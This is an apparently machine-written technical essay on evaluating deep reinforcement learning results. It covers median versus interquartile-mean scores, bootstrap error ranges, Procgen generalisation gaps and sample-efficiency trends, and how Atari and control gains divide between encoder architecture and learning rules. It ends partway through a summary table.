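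Real games aren't equally noisy, though. Some human-normalised scores reach thousands of percent, and their spread is just as large. If a single game has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.2, it contributes an error of $10\sqrt{2/5}/57 = 0.11$ to the average, more than six times the error from the other 56 games combined.

### Why the median is fragile

Researchers turned to the median to avoid this problem. They average each game's score over the seeds, sort the 57 averages and report the 29th, so no extreme game can dominate the result. But the median also has weaknesses, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail.

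The median score across games is insensitive to most of the data, so an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. It also depends heavily on chance variation in the few games near the middle, so it needs many more runs than other summary statistics to give a stable estimate.

The median across games is also biased when there are few runs. For example, an agent might always score 0.1 in one game and 1.0 in another, and score either 0 or 0.8 with equal probability in a third. Its true averages are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.4, so the true median is 0.4. With one seed, the median is either 0.1 or 0.8, which averages 0.45. With two seeds, it averages 0.425. The bias shrinks as seeds are added, so a median from three seeds isn't strictly comparable with one from twenty.

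### The interquartile mean and its error range

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. It pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose the pooled scores are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 3 and 20. The mean is 3.26, and the last score contributes 2.5 of that. The IQM drops two scores at each end and averages the other four, which gives 0.75. With five seeds on 57 games, the IQM averages about 142 scores, so luck in any one of them has little effect.

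To find the error range, they use a *stratified bootstrap*, which estimates how much the result would vary with new seeds by redrawing from the runs that already exist:

1. For each game separately, draw five scores at random from its five runs, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the IQM of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

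A bootstrap on one game with five runs works poorly because only 126 different draws are possible, but across 57 games the number of combinations is enormous. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of DER, the low-data version of Rainbow, and found that the ranges were too narrow with three runs per game and reliable from about ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that bootstrap ranges need more data than the classical formula to become tight, and suggests using that formula where the scores fit its assumptions.

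A comparison of two encoders should bootstrap the difference between their averages. Requiring that their separate ranges not overlap is too strict. In the one-game example, each average has a margin of 0.175, so two averages 0.30 apart have overlapping ranges. But the margin on their difference is 0.25, which is smaller than 0.30, so the range for the difference excludes zero.

The IQM discards the worst quarter of runs, so it might not rise at all if an encoder improved only a few games on which the agent had scored very badly. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the *optimality gap*, which is the average shortfall below a score of 100%, with any score above 100% counted as zero shortfall. The bootstrap redraws runs but never games, so its range doesn't measure whether a gain would carry over to other games.

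### What a re-analysis of published results found

Agarwal and colleagues trained five published agents 100 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100K. The original papers had used 5 to 20 runs. By drawing small sets of runs from this pool, Agarwal and colleagues showed how far luck could have moved a published median.

The number of runs could have changed the median substantially. For an agent called SPR, bias alone made the expected median differ by three points between 5 runs and 100, and SPR's lead over DrQ was only eight points. Detecting an artificial 25% increase in one set of SPR's scores required 25 runs per set using the median, and detecting a 10% increase required 100. The IQM needed far fewer. The medians mentioned earlier, 26.8% for DrQ and 24.8% for CURL, are only two points apart, so they give little reason to prefer either agent.

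How the score was chosen mattered even more. CURL's evaluation favoured the best scores seen, while most papers report performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in CURL's way, DER scored far above CURL's published results, so CURL had looked better than DER because of how it was measured.

They then examined the standard benchmark of 200 million frames, using 55 games and mostly five runs per game. M-IQN, a later relative of the distributional agent IQN, had been reported to have a better median than Rainbow, but the two agents' ranges overlapped substantially. So did the ranges for C51 and DQN once DQN used a newer optimiser, Adam. The mean was again a poor guide, because one game could shift it so much. Two agents scored above 5,000% in James Bond, which alone adds at least 90 percentage points to a mean over 55 games.

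On DeepMind Control, most agents did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. The comparison included CURL, RAD and DrQ, so the order of those three is less certain than their average scores suggest. This uncertainty doesn't extend to their lead of several hundred points over plain SAC. On Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that a new method beats its predecessor on a randomly chosen game. For several published improvements, it was only 50–70%.

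The newer methods may still work, because a wide range that includes zero can also include a useful gain. More runs would show whether there is one.

The Hadamax result is much harder to explain by luck. If the new encoder made no difference to PQN, the final score in each game would be equally likely to be higher or lower than before. It was higher in 43 games and lower in 12, with two ties. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 30,000 attempts. This test ignores the size of each difference, so it supports the claim that the encoder helps in most games, but it doesn't support the 80% figure.

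### What a generalisation gap measures

Papers on Procgen often report a *generalisation gap*, the score on training levels minus the score on new ones. A smaller gap looks like better generalisation. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared such gaps with the score of an agent that acts at random on the same levels.

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight games for 8 million steps and tested them on 100 new levels. PPO outputs a probability for each action, so during testing the agent can either draw each action according to those probabilities (sampled) or always take the most probable one (greedy). The table shows scores on new levels for five of the games, averaged over six runs.

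| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same trained network scores five times as high as random play when it samples its actions, but only half as high when it picks them greedily. This may be because a greedy agent can repeat a failing move forever, while random variation would eventually free it. Greedy play scores higher in FruitBot, so neither way of testing is always better. Keshari also checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects. All eleven that tested on new levels sampled the actions of their PPO-style agents, but in nine of them nothing in the code at the point of testing showed that this was a deliberate choice.

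A smaller gap between scores on training levels and new levels does not always mean better generalisation, as Keshari's comparison of two encoders shows. After 25 million steps on Heist, the IMPALA encoder had a gap of 4.47, and a variant that combines features at several scales had a gap of 3.41, a statistically clear difference. But their scores on new levels were about 2.7 and 3.3, and random play scores 3.15. Both agents had learned the training levels, but there is no good evidence that either had learned anything useful for new ones. In StarPilot, the whole difference between the two gaps came from the training levels, so the smaller gap reflects slightly worse training and no better generalisation.

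Even the choice of test levels affected whether the difference between encoders was statistically significant. Keshari scored the same Heist agents on three random draws of levels, and the p-value for the difference on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

These agents trained for less time than usual and were weaker than standard ones, so the problem may be milder elsewhere. Still, measuring random play takes only minutes. Comparing scores on new levels directly, as the Impoola paper did for its 17% gain, is also safer than comparing gaps.

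### Small sets of games

Testing on all 57 Atari games takes a lot of compute, so many papers use fewer, and the choice of games can create an apparent gain. Suppose a new encoder makes no difference, and the measured difference on each game is noise with the standard error of 0.126 from the earlier example. A researcher who picks the ten most favourable games after seeing the results will find an average gain of about 0.18, or 18 points. Researchers can also create a false gain unintentionally if they develop an encoder on a few games, keep the changes that help there and then report results on those same games.

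A fixed set of games chosen in advance avoids the problem, but some sets predict the full benchmark result much better than others. *Atari-5* (2022) searches for the games that best predict the median score over all 57 Atari games. The best single game predicted it better than the seven games used in the first DQN paper, while several games had almost no predictive value. Estimates from the recommended five-game set were usually within 10% of the true median.

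Kooi and colleagues used the related sets of three and ten games to test Hadamax in other agents. As Kooi and colleagues describe it, the predicted median is a weighted product of the scores:

$$\hat{t} = \prod_i (1 + Z_i)^{c_i} - 1,$$

where $Z_i$ is the human-normalised score in game $i$, as a percentage, and $c_i$ is the game's weight. For the three-game set, the weights are 0.37 for Battle Zone, 0.51 for Name This Game and 0.10 for Phoenix. Doubling the score in Battle Zone alone therefore multiplies the prediction by about $2^{0.37} = 1.29$. The 30% gain reported for Rainbow with Hadamax is no larger than one good game could produce.

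The three-game set works reasonably well where we can check it. Applying the formula to PQN's scores with and without Hadamax on those games gives a gain of roughly 65%, compared with 80% on the full benchmark. An error of about 15 percentage points is tolerable for a gain of 80%, but not for the 20% gain reported for DQN.

Sokar and Castro show a workable compromise. They ran most of their pooling experiments on 20 games taken from earlier studies and checked the main results on all 60. They reported the IQM with stratified bootstrap ranges throughout.

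### From scores to sample efficiency

Once a gain is clearly real, its size still depends on the metric. Gallici and colleagues compare PQN after 400 million frames with Rainbow after 200 million:

| | Median | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 245% | 1,440% | 40 |
| Rainbow | 230% | 1,461% | 43 |

PQN is 7% better by the median, 1% worse by the mean and three games behind by the last measure. The size of a score gain is also hard to interpret. Going from 20% to 40% of human performance and from 200% to 400% are both doublings, but they may not be equally difficult or useful.

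Dorner avoids this by fixing the score and counting the experience needed to reach it. If an agent needs $S$ samples, its sample efficiency is

$$\text{sample efficiency} = \frac{1}{S}.$$

An agent that reaches the same score in half the frames is twice as sample-efficient, whatever the game or scoring scale. However, the measured gain can change with the target score, because two learning curves can be far apart at one score and close together at another.

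### Dorner's trend

Dorner applied this measure to published learning curves from three areas: the median over 57 Atari games, simulated bodies controlled from joint positions, and DeepMind Control tasks learned from camera images. For each target score, Dorner noted how many samples each agent needed, tracked the best result to date and fitted an exponential curve. On Atari, the time for sample efficiency to double depended on the target:

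| Target: the final score of | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| DQN | 11 months |
| Double DQN | 10 months |
| Dueling agent | 15 months |
| C51 | 18 months |

These correspond to yearly gains of 1.6 to 2.3 times. Doubling times were 5 to 24 months for control from joint positions and 4 to 9 months for control from images.

Dorner also separated the effect of better methods from that of more data. The best median score on Atari doubled about every 12 months when frames were unlimited, but every 23 months at a fixed 200 million frames. Roughly half of the apparent progress therefore came from using more frames, as the largest projects increased their frames per game 450-fold in about five years.

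The trend has several weaknesses. Dorner couldn't retune the older agents, and tuning can make a large difference. Rainbow needed less than a tenth as many samples to reach low scores after others retuned it for small amounts of data. DQN's published curve also falls short of its reported final score, which makes the starting point look worse than it was. The image-based trend covers only about two years, and extending it for another six and a half implies, implausibly, that an agent could learn to walk from a single sample.

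On Atari, this trend mostly excludes gains from better encoders. Thirteen agents had curves detailed enough for the fit. They include the dueling agent, whose head differs from DQN's, and agents with trainable noise in their dense layers. But most are variants of DQN, and Dorner notes that network size stayed constant across them. IMPALA appears in Dorner's figures on final scores but not in the sample-efficiency fit. The Atari trend therefore mainly reflects changes to learning rules, heads and exploration with a nearly fixed encoder, and we can't use it to estimate how fast progress would have been if encoders had improved too.

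Dorner credits much of the image-based control trend, however, to methods that help an agent extract information from images, such as training the encoder on an extra task or showing it altered copies of each frame. These methods act on the encoder but aren't new architectures. This trend was the fastest of the three but is also the least certain.

### Converting the Hadamax gain

The 80% gain in score can also be stated as a saving in frames. Reaching Rainbow's final score after 200 million frames takes about 90 million frames with Hadamax and 260 million without it. That is 2.9 times fewer, or about one and a half doublings of sample efficiency. At the rates Dorner found on Atari, that much progress took between 15 and 28 months, although Dorner's targets were lower than Rainbow's score.

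The figure of 260 million is uncertain. Gallici and colleagues, who ran the original PQN, write that it needed 300 million frames to match Rainbow, which would make the saving 3.3-fold. They used three seeds, and Rainbow's score came from a single run per game. Small errors in score lead to large errors in the frame count where the learning curve is nearly flat. On the ten-game set, PQN's score rose from 191 to 243 between 200 and 400 million frames, or about 0.26 points per million. At that slope, a 10-point error in the target score changes the number of frames PQN needs to reach it by 38 million.

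The exploration schedules also differ in length. PQN starts with random moves and reduces them over the first tenth of the planned run, which is 40 million frames in a 400-million-frame run and 20 million in a 200-million-frame run. PQN's 260 million frames come from the longer run and Hadamax's 90 million from the shorter one, so PQN spent about 20 million more frames exploring. Subtracting them would lower the saving to a factor of about 2.7, but this correction is crude, since the extra exploration may have helped PQN later. Because the schedule depends on the planned length, a Hadamax run planned for only 90 million frames also wouldn't give quite the same result as a longer run at its 90-million mark. A clean comparison would train both versions with exploration schedules of the same length in frames.

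Test conditions matter more than either of these. When Gallici and colleagues turned on sticky actions and stopped treating a lost life as the end of the game, PQN needed 800 million frames to overtake a version of Rainbow tested the same way. Nobody has published the same figure for Hadamax, so its saving under these stricter conditions is unknown.

The saving is smaller when measured in running time or arithmetic, because Hadamax takes more than twice as long per frame and needs about 17 times the arithmetic.

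| Resource | Original encoder | Hadamax | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 260 million | 90 million | 2.9 times |
| GPU time per game | 130 minutes | 101 minutes | 1.3 times |
| Encoder and head arithmetic (relative) | 260 | about 1,500 | 0.17 times |

The new encoder cuts the experience needed to reach the target by a factor of 2.9, which would be valuable to someone building robots, because experience on a robot is slow and expensive to collect. Someone paying for graphics processors to train on a fast simulator would cut running time by a factor of only about 1.3. The new encoder also needs nearly six times as many arithmetic operations to reach the target. Running time per step rises much less than arithmetic per step, probably because simulating the games takes part of the time and the small original network leaves much of the processor idle. The saving in time could disappear on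 hardware that the original encoder already kept busy.

### Gains that change with scale

The last row of the table is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for the same result. This factor can vary with the amount of compute, so it is not necessarily a fixed property of the method.

Suppose that the error of both methods falls as a power of compute $C$, with $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the compute that the new method needs gives a gain of

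$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ vanishes and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's error falls faster, the gain grows with compute. With $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.10$, for example, it grows by a factor of 1.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of 10 for a 100,000-fold increase. If the same trends held at smaller scales, the new method would be worse than the old one at a small enough scale.

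Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in language models. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target prediction error and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating the fitted curves to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77-fold. By contrast, Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent, so those improvements gave a gain of a roughly constant factor.

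A small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the extrapolated figure for 2017. Poor tuning may also distort the figure, since few people have studied how best to enlarge an LSTM. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7. The Transformer's gain is well established as large, but its exact size at any given scale remains uncertain.

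Gundlach and colleagues also found that changes made together can yield less than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the gains they measured one at a time predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes together gave 7.9-fold. Multiplying savings from separate papers, such as one on a new encoder and one on a new learning rule, may therefore overstate what the two would save together.

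No comparable scaling study exists for image encoders in reinforcement learning, but their gains also seem to depend on scale. Widening Rainbow's dense layer eightfold cut its score by around 40%. A change that only reversed this loss would show a gain of about 67% at that width and none at the normal width. Gains at large widths should therefore also be stated relative to the old network at its best size. Kooi and colleagues tested Hadamax with five and seven convolutional layers, and neither version beat the three-layer one after 40 million frames. They stopped there, so we don't know whether the extra layers would help at 200 million.

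A researcher can first check how the gain changes with scale without any new training, by using existing learning curves to find how many frames each encoder needs to reach several target scores, such as 50%, 100% and 150%, and calculating the saving at each. If the saving stays near a factor of 2.9 throughout, that single factor describes the encoder well. If it rises or falls steadily, the researcher should report the saving at every target. Testing larger networks would still take new runs, with both encoders trained and tuned at each of several widths.

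## How gains from architecture compare with gains from learning rules

On Atari, replacing a shallow encoder with the IMPALA encoder multiplied the median score by about 2.1, and switching the agent from A3C to IMPALA multiplied it by about 1.7. That experiment varied both the encoder and the agent. Most others since 2013 varied only one, which is still useful evidence if the other stayed fixed. In those studies, a better encoder roughly doubled Atari scores, a somewhat smaller gain than Rainbow's combined changes to DQN produced. The balance differs outside Atari, and some networks help only when the training procedure changes too.

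### DQN with and without its convolutional network

DQN's designers trained several versions of the agent on five games, for a fifth of the usual number of frames. They kept the convolutional network and switched the replay memory and the target network on or off. They also tried a single linear layer in place of the convolutional network. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, of a course on reinforcement learning, puts the scores side by side:

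| Game | Linear | Convolutional, neither addition | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Brunskill concludes from the first two columns of scores that a deep network alone sometimes hurt performance. But DQN's designers gave the linear agent both replay and a target network, so those two columns differ in the learning rule as well as the network. (Replay determines which experience goes into each update, so it counts as part of the learning rule here.)

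The linear agent is comparable to the agent in the last column because both use replay and the target network. Replacing the linear network with the convolutional one multiplied the score by 3.2 in River Raid and by about 100 in Breakout. Adding replay and the target network to the convolutional agent's learning rule multiplied the score by 3.6 in Space Invaders and by about 100 in Breakout.

We can't calculate each addition's share of the gain because there is no linear agent with the plain learning rule. But as with DMLab-30, we can rank the two main effects by comparing the agents that have only one addition. The learning rule had the larger effect in three of the five games (Enduro, River Raid and Seaquest), where the linear agent with the better rule beats the convolutional agent with the plain one. The two agents practically tie in Breakout and Space Invaders.

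The interaction between architecture and learning rule matters more than which of the two ranks higher. In Breakout, each mixed agent, which has only one of the two changes, scores 3, while the full agent, which has both, scores 317. Breakout scores can't be negative, so the interaction is at least 317 − 3 − 3 = 311 points. Almost the entire gain required both changes, so it can't usefully be credited to either one.

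These early results are somewhat biased towards the full agent. Three of the five games were among those DQN's designers had used to choose its settings. The linear agent also worked directly from pixels, so the comparison shows the value of having an encoder at all. Liang and colleagues later got much better performance from linear agents by giving them better features.

### Rainbow, with the encoder held fixed

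Hessel and colleagues kept DQN's three convolutional layers when they built Rainbow, so none of its gain came from a new encoder. The median human-normalized score over 57 games rose from 79% for DQN to 223% for Rainbow, a factor of 2.8. When games started from positions taken from human play, it rose from 68% to 153%, a factor of 2.3. The saving in experience was much larger, a factor of about 29, because Rainbow matched DQN's final score after 7 million frames instead of 200 million.

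They then removed each of the six changes in turn:

| Part removed | Kind of change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Learning rule | Large drop |
| Multi-step targets | Learning rule | Large drop |
| Distributional output | Learning rule and head | Drop, but only after about 40 million frames |
| Noisy layers | Exploration, through the head | Drop, with small gains in some games |
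| Dueling network | Head | No significant difference |
| Double Q-learning | Learning rule | Little difference |

The full agent beat each of the two versions that lacked either prioritised replay or multi-step targets in 53 of the 57 games. These two components provide the clearest learning-rule gains in the Atari results, since neither changes the network architecture.

Removing the dueling network, the only purely architectural part of Rainbow, made no significant difference. This doesn't show that architecture matters little, because Wang and colleagues found a clear gain when they added the dueling head to a simpler agent. Other parts of Rainbow may provide some of the same benefit, in which case removing the dueling head understates what it can contribute. The dueling network also changes the head rather than the encoder, so this result doesn't test encoder architecture.

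The gain from a learning-rule change can shrink in the same way, as double Q-learning shows. It corrects a tendency to overestimate returns, but Rainbow's distributional head can't represent returns above 10, and actual returns were often higher, so the agent underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this limit offset the overestimation, and that double Q-learning might matter more if the head could represent a wider range of returns.

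The factor of 2.8 also includes changes that aren't on the list of six. DQN's 79% came from an earlier paper that used an older optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Rainbow used a newer one, Adam, with a learning rate chosen from three candidates. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) clarified how much this matters in *Revisiting Rainbow* by retraining DQN on 60 Atari games with five runs each. Adam with a plain squared error did far better than the original optimiser, RMSProp, with the original Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. But with RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better than the squared error. The Huber loss was therefore a reasonable choice for DQN's original optimiser, and later researchers kept it after the optimiser changed.

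### Rainbow on small tasks

Repeating the Rainbow study takes a lot of compute. Castro (2021) estimates in *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* that running one agent five times on each of 57 games takes about 34,200 GPU-hours. Each ablation would take that many again.

Obando-Ceron and Castro therefore added and removed the same six parts on much smaller tasks. They used four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 100 runs per setting, and MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games, with 10 runs. The full combination again worked best overall, but the effects of individual parts changed. Adding only the distributional output to DQN lowered the score in Acrobot, a task with a two-part pendulum, and in the miniature Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow raised the score in MountainCar and the miniature Seaquest. A learning-rule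 change that raises scores on Atari can therefore lower them on other tasks, just as the IMPALA encoder helped A3C but mostly lowered PQN's scores.

The study also varied the number and width of the layers. Two or three layers with at least 256 units generally worked best, but the choice made little difference to performance outside the pole-balancing task.

These tasks require very little image processing, so the results are weak evidence that networks don't matter. The pole-balancing agent receives four numbers instead of an image. MinAtar supplies a 10 × 10 grid with a separate channel for each type of object, so the agent doesn't have to learn to tell the ball from the paddle. The results are useful for comparing learning rules, and the 100 runs make them unusually precise, but we can infer little from them about how much a better image encoder would improve performance on the full games.

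### The encoder's share in Beyond the Rainbow

Later Atari agents changed the encoder and other components at the same time. BBF, for example, combines its widened IMPALA encoder with periodic resets of parts of the network and with multi-step targets that span fewer steps as training proceeds. Its overall score therefore reflects the combined effect of the architecture and the learning rule.

*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) better separates the gains from architecture and learning rules. It describes BTR, an agent that adds the IMPALA encoder and several other changes to Rainbow. BTR's designers removed one component at a time and tested each version on the five Atari-5 games with four seeds. The encoder had the largest effect, raising the interquartile mean by 142%. The full agent scored 7.7, or 770% of human level, which implies a score of about 3.2 without the encoder.

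The BTR paper also tests Rainbow with the IMPALA encoder, which scored 6.3. It correctly presents this as evidence that the encoder alone isn't enough, but the result also shows that the encoder closed most of the gap between Rainbow and BTR. With the encoder in place, BTR's other changes together multiplied the score by 7.7 / 6.3 = 1.22, whereas adding the encoder to those other changes multiplied it by 2.42.

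The mixed agents give the same ranking. Rainbow with the new encoder scores 6.3, and BTR without it scores about 3.2, so the encoder has the larger main effect whatever plain Rainbow would have scored. If the two factors simply multiply, the encoder accounts for about 81% of the logarithmic gain:

$$\frac{\ln 2.42}{\ln 2.42 + \ln 1.22} = \frac{0.884}{1.083} \approx 0.81$$

The exact share is uncertain because, without plain Rainbow's score on the same games, the multiplication is an assumption. Atari-5 was also designed to predict the median score on the full benchmark using a weighted formula, so an interquartile mean over its five games may not match the result on all 57.

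BTR was also designed to reduce training time as well as raise scores. Running many copies of the game in parallel let it train with only 781,000 updates, compared with 12.5 million for Rainbow, and without this change training took 328% longer. A comparison of scores shows little of this benefit, although parallel running makes a computationally demanding encoder much more practical on a desktop computer.

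### Larger heads in continuous control

For control from camera images, the best-known architecture study is about the head. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, started from DrQ and left its encoder and learning rule alone. DrQ's actor and critic each have two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The study replaced them with deeper networks built from blocks of the kind used in Transformers:

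$$x \mapsto x + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_1\,\mathrm{norm}(x)\bigr)$$

The critic had four of these blocks and the actor two. At first the larger networks often did worse than the small ones, and on some tasks they hardly learned.

Bjorck and colleagues found evidence that unstable training, rather than overfitting, caused a large network to fail at swinging up a pole on a cart. Overfitting was plausible because these agents train on relatively little data. But if the large critic had been memorising that data, its error on stored experience should have been low, and it grew dramatically instead. The gradients also grew during training and had large spikes.

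The instability plausibly comes from how the actor learns. DrQ adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate, so the actor's gradient passes backwards through every layer of the critic. Each layer can amplify the gradient by up to $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input. In a plain stack of layers these factors multiply, so eight layers with a factor of 1.5 each could amplify a gradient $1.5^8 \approx 26$ times.

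*Spectral normalisation*, a method from image generation, divides each layer's weights by that factor:

$$W \;\rightarrow\; \frac{W}{\sigma_{\max}(W)}$$

No normalised layer can then amplify the gradient. The guarantee is weaker in the actual networks, because residual connections add to the signal and Bjorck and colleagues left the first and last layers unnormalised. Even so, normalisation let the larger networks train fairly steadily and beat the small ones on nearly every task. The method changes neither the target nor the loss, so the result counts as a gain from architecture.

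### How large the gain was

Bjorck and colleagues compared three agents on 15 DeepMind Control tasks after 500,000 steps, with ten seeds each: DrQ, DrQ with new heads, and Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience that the model generates. They report that the new heads improved performance by more than the difference between DrQ and Dreamer, which they treat as a typical gain from an algorithmic innovation.

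That conclusion depends on whose baseline scores we use. Their main table uses their own runs of DrQ and Dreamer. An appendix table uses scores supplied by the designers of those two agents. These are the averages over the 15 tasks, with differences calculated before rounding:

| | Own runs of the baselines | Baseline designers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ with larger, normalised heads | 782 | 782 |
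| DrQ with its usual heads | 641 | 752 |
| Dreamer | 605 | 649 |
| Gain from the new heads | 141 | 30 |
| Lead of DrQ over Dreamer | 37 | 103 |

The architecture gain is nearly four times the gap between the agents when calculated from the study's own runs, but less than a third of the gap when calculated from the designers' scores.

One good reason to use the study's own runs is that both versions of DrQ share the same code and hardware. The margin of error on the 141-point gain is about 48 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. But DrQ scored 111 points lower in these runs than in its designers' runs, and its results varied much more between seeds. On the ball-in-cup task, for example, its standard deviation was 262 instead of 21. Some runs probably failed outright. If so, much of the 141-point gain came from preventing failures that DrQ's designers rarely saw, and the gain over a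 baseline that trains reliably is closer to 30 points.

DrQ's lead over Dreamer is a poor measure of progress in learning rules. Neither agent was developed from the other, and they differ in their networks as well as their learning rules. The margin of error on the 37-point lead is about 42 points in the study's runs, so DrQ may not be ahead. The estimate also depends heavily on which two agents are compared. The 2020 gain from plain SAC to DrQ was over 600 points on six of these tasks, although most of that came from shifting the images.

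The evidence that larger heads can help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help. Bjorck and colleagues repeated the test with DrQ-v2, a successor of DrQ that uses the DDPG learning rule. After 500,000 frames, the average score on five tasks was 721 with the usual heads, 41 with larger heads, and 863 with larger heads plus spectral normalisation, a gain of 142 points over the usual heads. After a million frames, the gain was 135. The results are therefore similar under two learning rules, at least in this group's code.

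Enlarging the head lengthened a DrQ training step from 98 to 125 milliseconds and raised memory use by about 17%. These increases were relatively small because the convolutional layers already took most of the time and memory.

Several later designs also enlarge the network and then stabilise it. SimBa and BRO, both from 2024, use residual connections and layer normalisation. SimBa's results are easier to interpret because researchers can put it into an existing agent without changing the learning rule. BRO also changes how the agent explores and how its critic learns, so its overall score doesn't isolate the network's contribution. SimbaV2 has the same problem because it adds a distributional loss along with new normalisation.

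### Learning-rule gains in continuous control

Changing the loss while keeping the same network can matter just as much. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) describes DecQN, an agent that chooses the force at each joint from a short list of levels. It estimates a separate value for each joint's choice, then combines these into one value before computing the error. An older agent, BDQ, instead uses a loss that trains the joints independently.

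Training DecQN with BDQ's loss made it clearly worse and less stable, particularly on bodies with many joints. This makes sense because whether bending a knee helps depends on what the hip does at the same time, and no encoder could supply that information if the loss doesn't account for it.

The same study removed multi-step targets, double Q-learning and prioritised replay from DecQN, one at a time. Final scores mostly did not fall, and the main effect was slower learning on the more complex tasks. Two of these components were the most important in Rainbow on Atari, so their value depends on the benchmark and on when in training researchers measure it.

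In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran over 33,000 experiments on the components of actor-critic agents. The agents chose three settings for a pump controller in a simulated water treatment plant. Each choice brought an immediate reward and had no effect on later choices.

The probability distribution that the actor draws its actions from made the largest difference, and changing it within one algorithm often mattered more than changing the algorithm. The usual choice is a Gaussian, which has no limits, so its actions need clipping or squashing to stay within the allowed range. The beta distribution has limits built in, and it gave the best combination of high reward and consistent results.

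The effect of other changes also depended on the distribution. When Shah and colleagues raised the number of actor updates per step from 1 to 30, agents with a beta distribution earned more reward and became more consistent. Agents with a Gaussian distribution earned about the same reward but became less consistent, and SAC's variation between runs rose fourfold.

The distribution is hard to classify as architecture or as part of the learning rule. It changes both the head's outputs and the probabilities that enter the actor's loss, so it resembles the distributional outputs of C51. The size of the critic is plainly architecture. Widening its two hidden layers from 64 to 256 units reduced the variation between runs at every learning rate tested. The agents kept updating the critic until its error was small or they reached a limit of 100 updates, which helped the larger network use its capacity.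 With fewer updates, the benefit might be smaller.

This study is strong evidence that details of the actor and its updates matter. It doesn't test encoders, because the agent receives no observations to encode.

### When a better network can't help

Some tasks give the learning rule nothing to work with until the agent explores better. Hessel and colleagues give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must carry out many actions before earning any points. If an agent has never received a reward, its Q-learning target is

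$$Y = 0 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

A network that outputs zero for every action satisfies this equation exactly, whether its encoder is small or very large. Neither encoder therefore gets a training signal for distinguishing a key from a skull.

An agent that plays at random may take far too long to find the first reward. If it needs 20 particular moves in a row and picks each at random from four options, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. A different exploration method can change those odds, but a larger encoder doesn't.

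The ablations partly support this reasoning. Removing Rainbow's noisy layers, which it uses to explore instead of making random moves, caused large drops in several games. Obando-Ceron and Castro also found that noisy layers tended to help in Acrobot and MountainCar, where the agent gets no positive feedback until it reaches a goal. When Truong and colleagues tested agents on Freeway, IMPALA scored zero with both encoders, while PPO usually learned to cross the road. Exploration isn't part of the learning rule in the narrow sense, but these gains didn't come from an encoder.

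Bjorck and colleagues offer a counterexample. In a version of the cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, their larger heads raised DrQ's score from 149 to 621 without any special exploration method, and they suggest that such tasks may not always need one. But DrQ's designers had reached 520 with the usual heads, and scores with the larger heads had a standard deviation of 311 between runs, so the improvement over 520 could be noise.

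Learning a model of the environment may also help when rewards are rare, since the agent can practise inside the model. Dreamer's designers reported scores of 800 on the same cart task and 789 on a pendulum task, while DrQ with larger heads reached 621 and 586. On a difficult reaching task, however, Dreamer scored only 95, compared with 875 for DrQ with larger heads. When Bjorck and colleagues ran Dreamer themselves, it scored 268 on the cart task and 494 on the pendulum task, below DrQ with larger heads on both.

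In other cases a larger network helps only after the loss or the training procedure changes. DQN's convolutional network achieved little without replay and a target network. A single wide expert improved DER, which learns a distribution over returns, but did not significantly improve a DQN trained with squared error. The later success of such networks is due to both the architecture and the loss, since neither change produced the full gain without the other.

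### The record in one table

The table leaves out results that changed everything at once. "Fixed" refers to the factor that the study wasn't measuring.

| Study | What varied | What was fixed | Gain from architecture | Gain from learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's designers, 2015 | Network type; replay and target network | Each in turn, with one combination missing | 3 to about 100 times, raw points | 4 to about 100 times, raw points |
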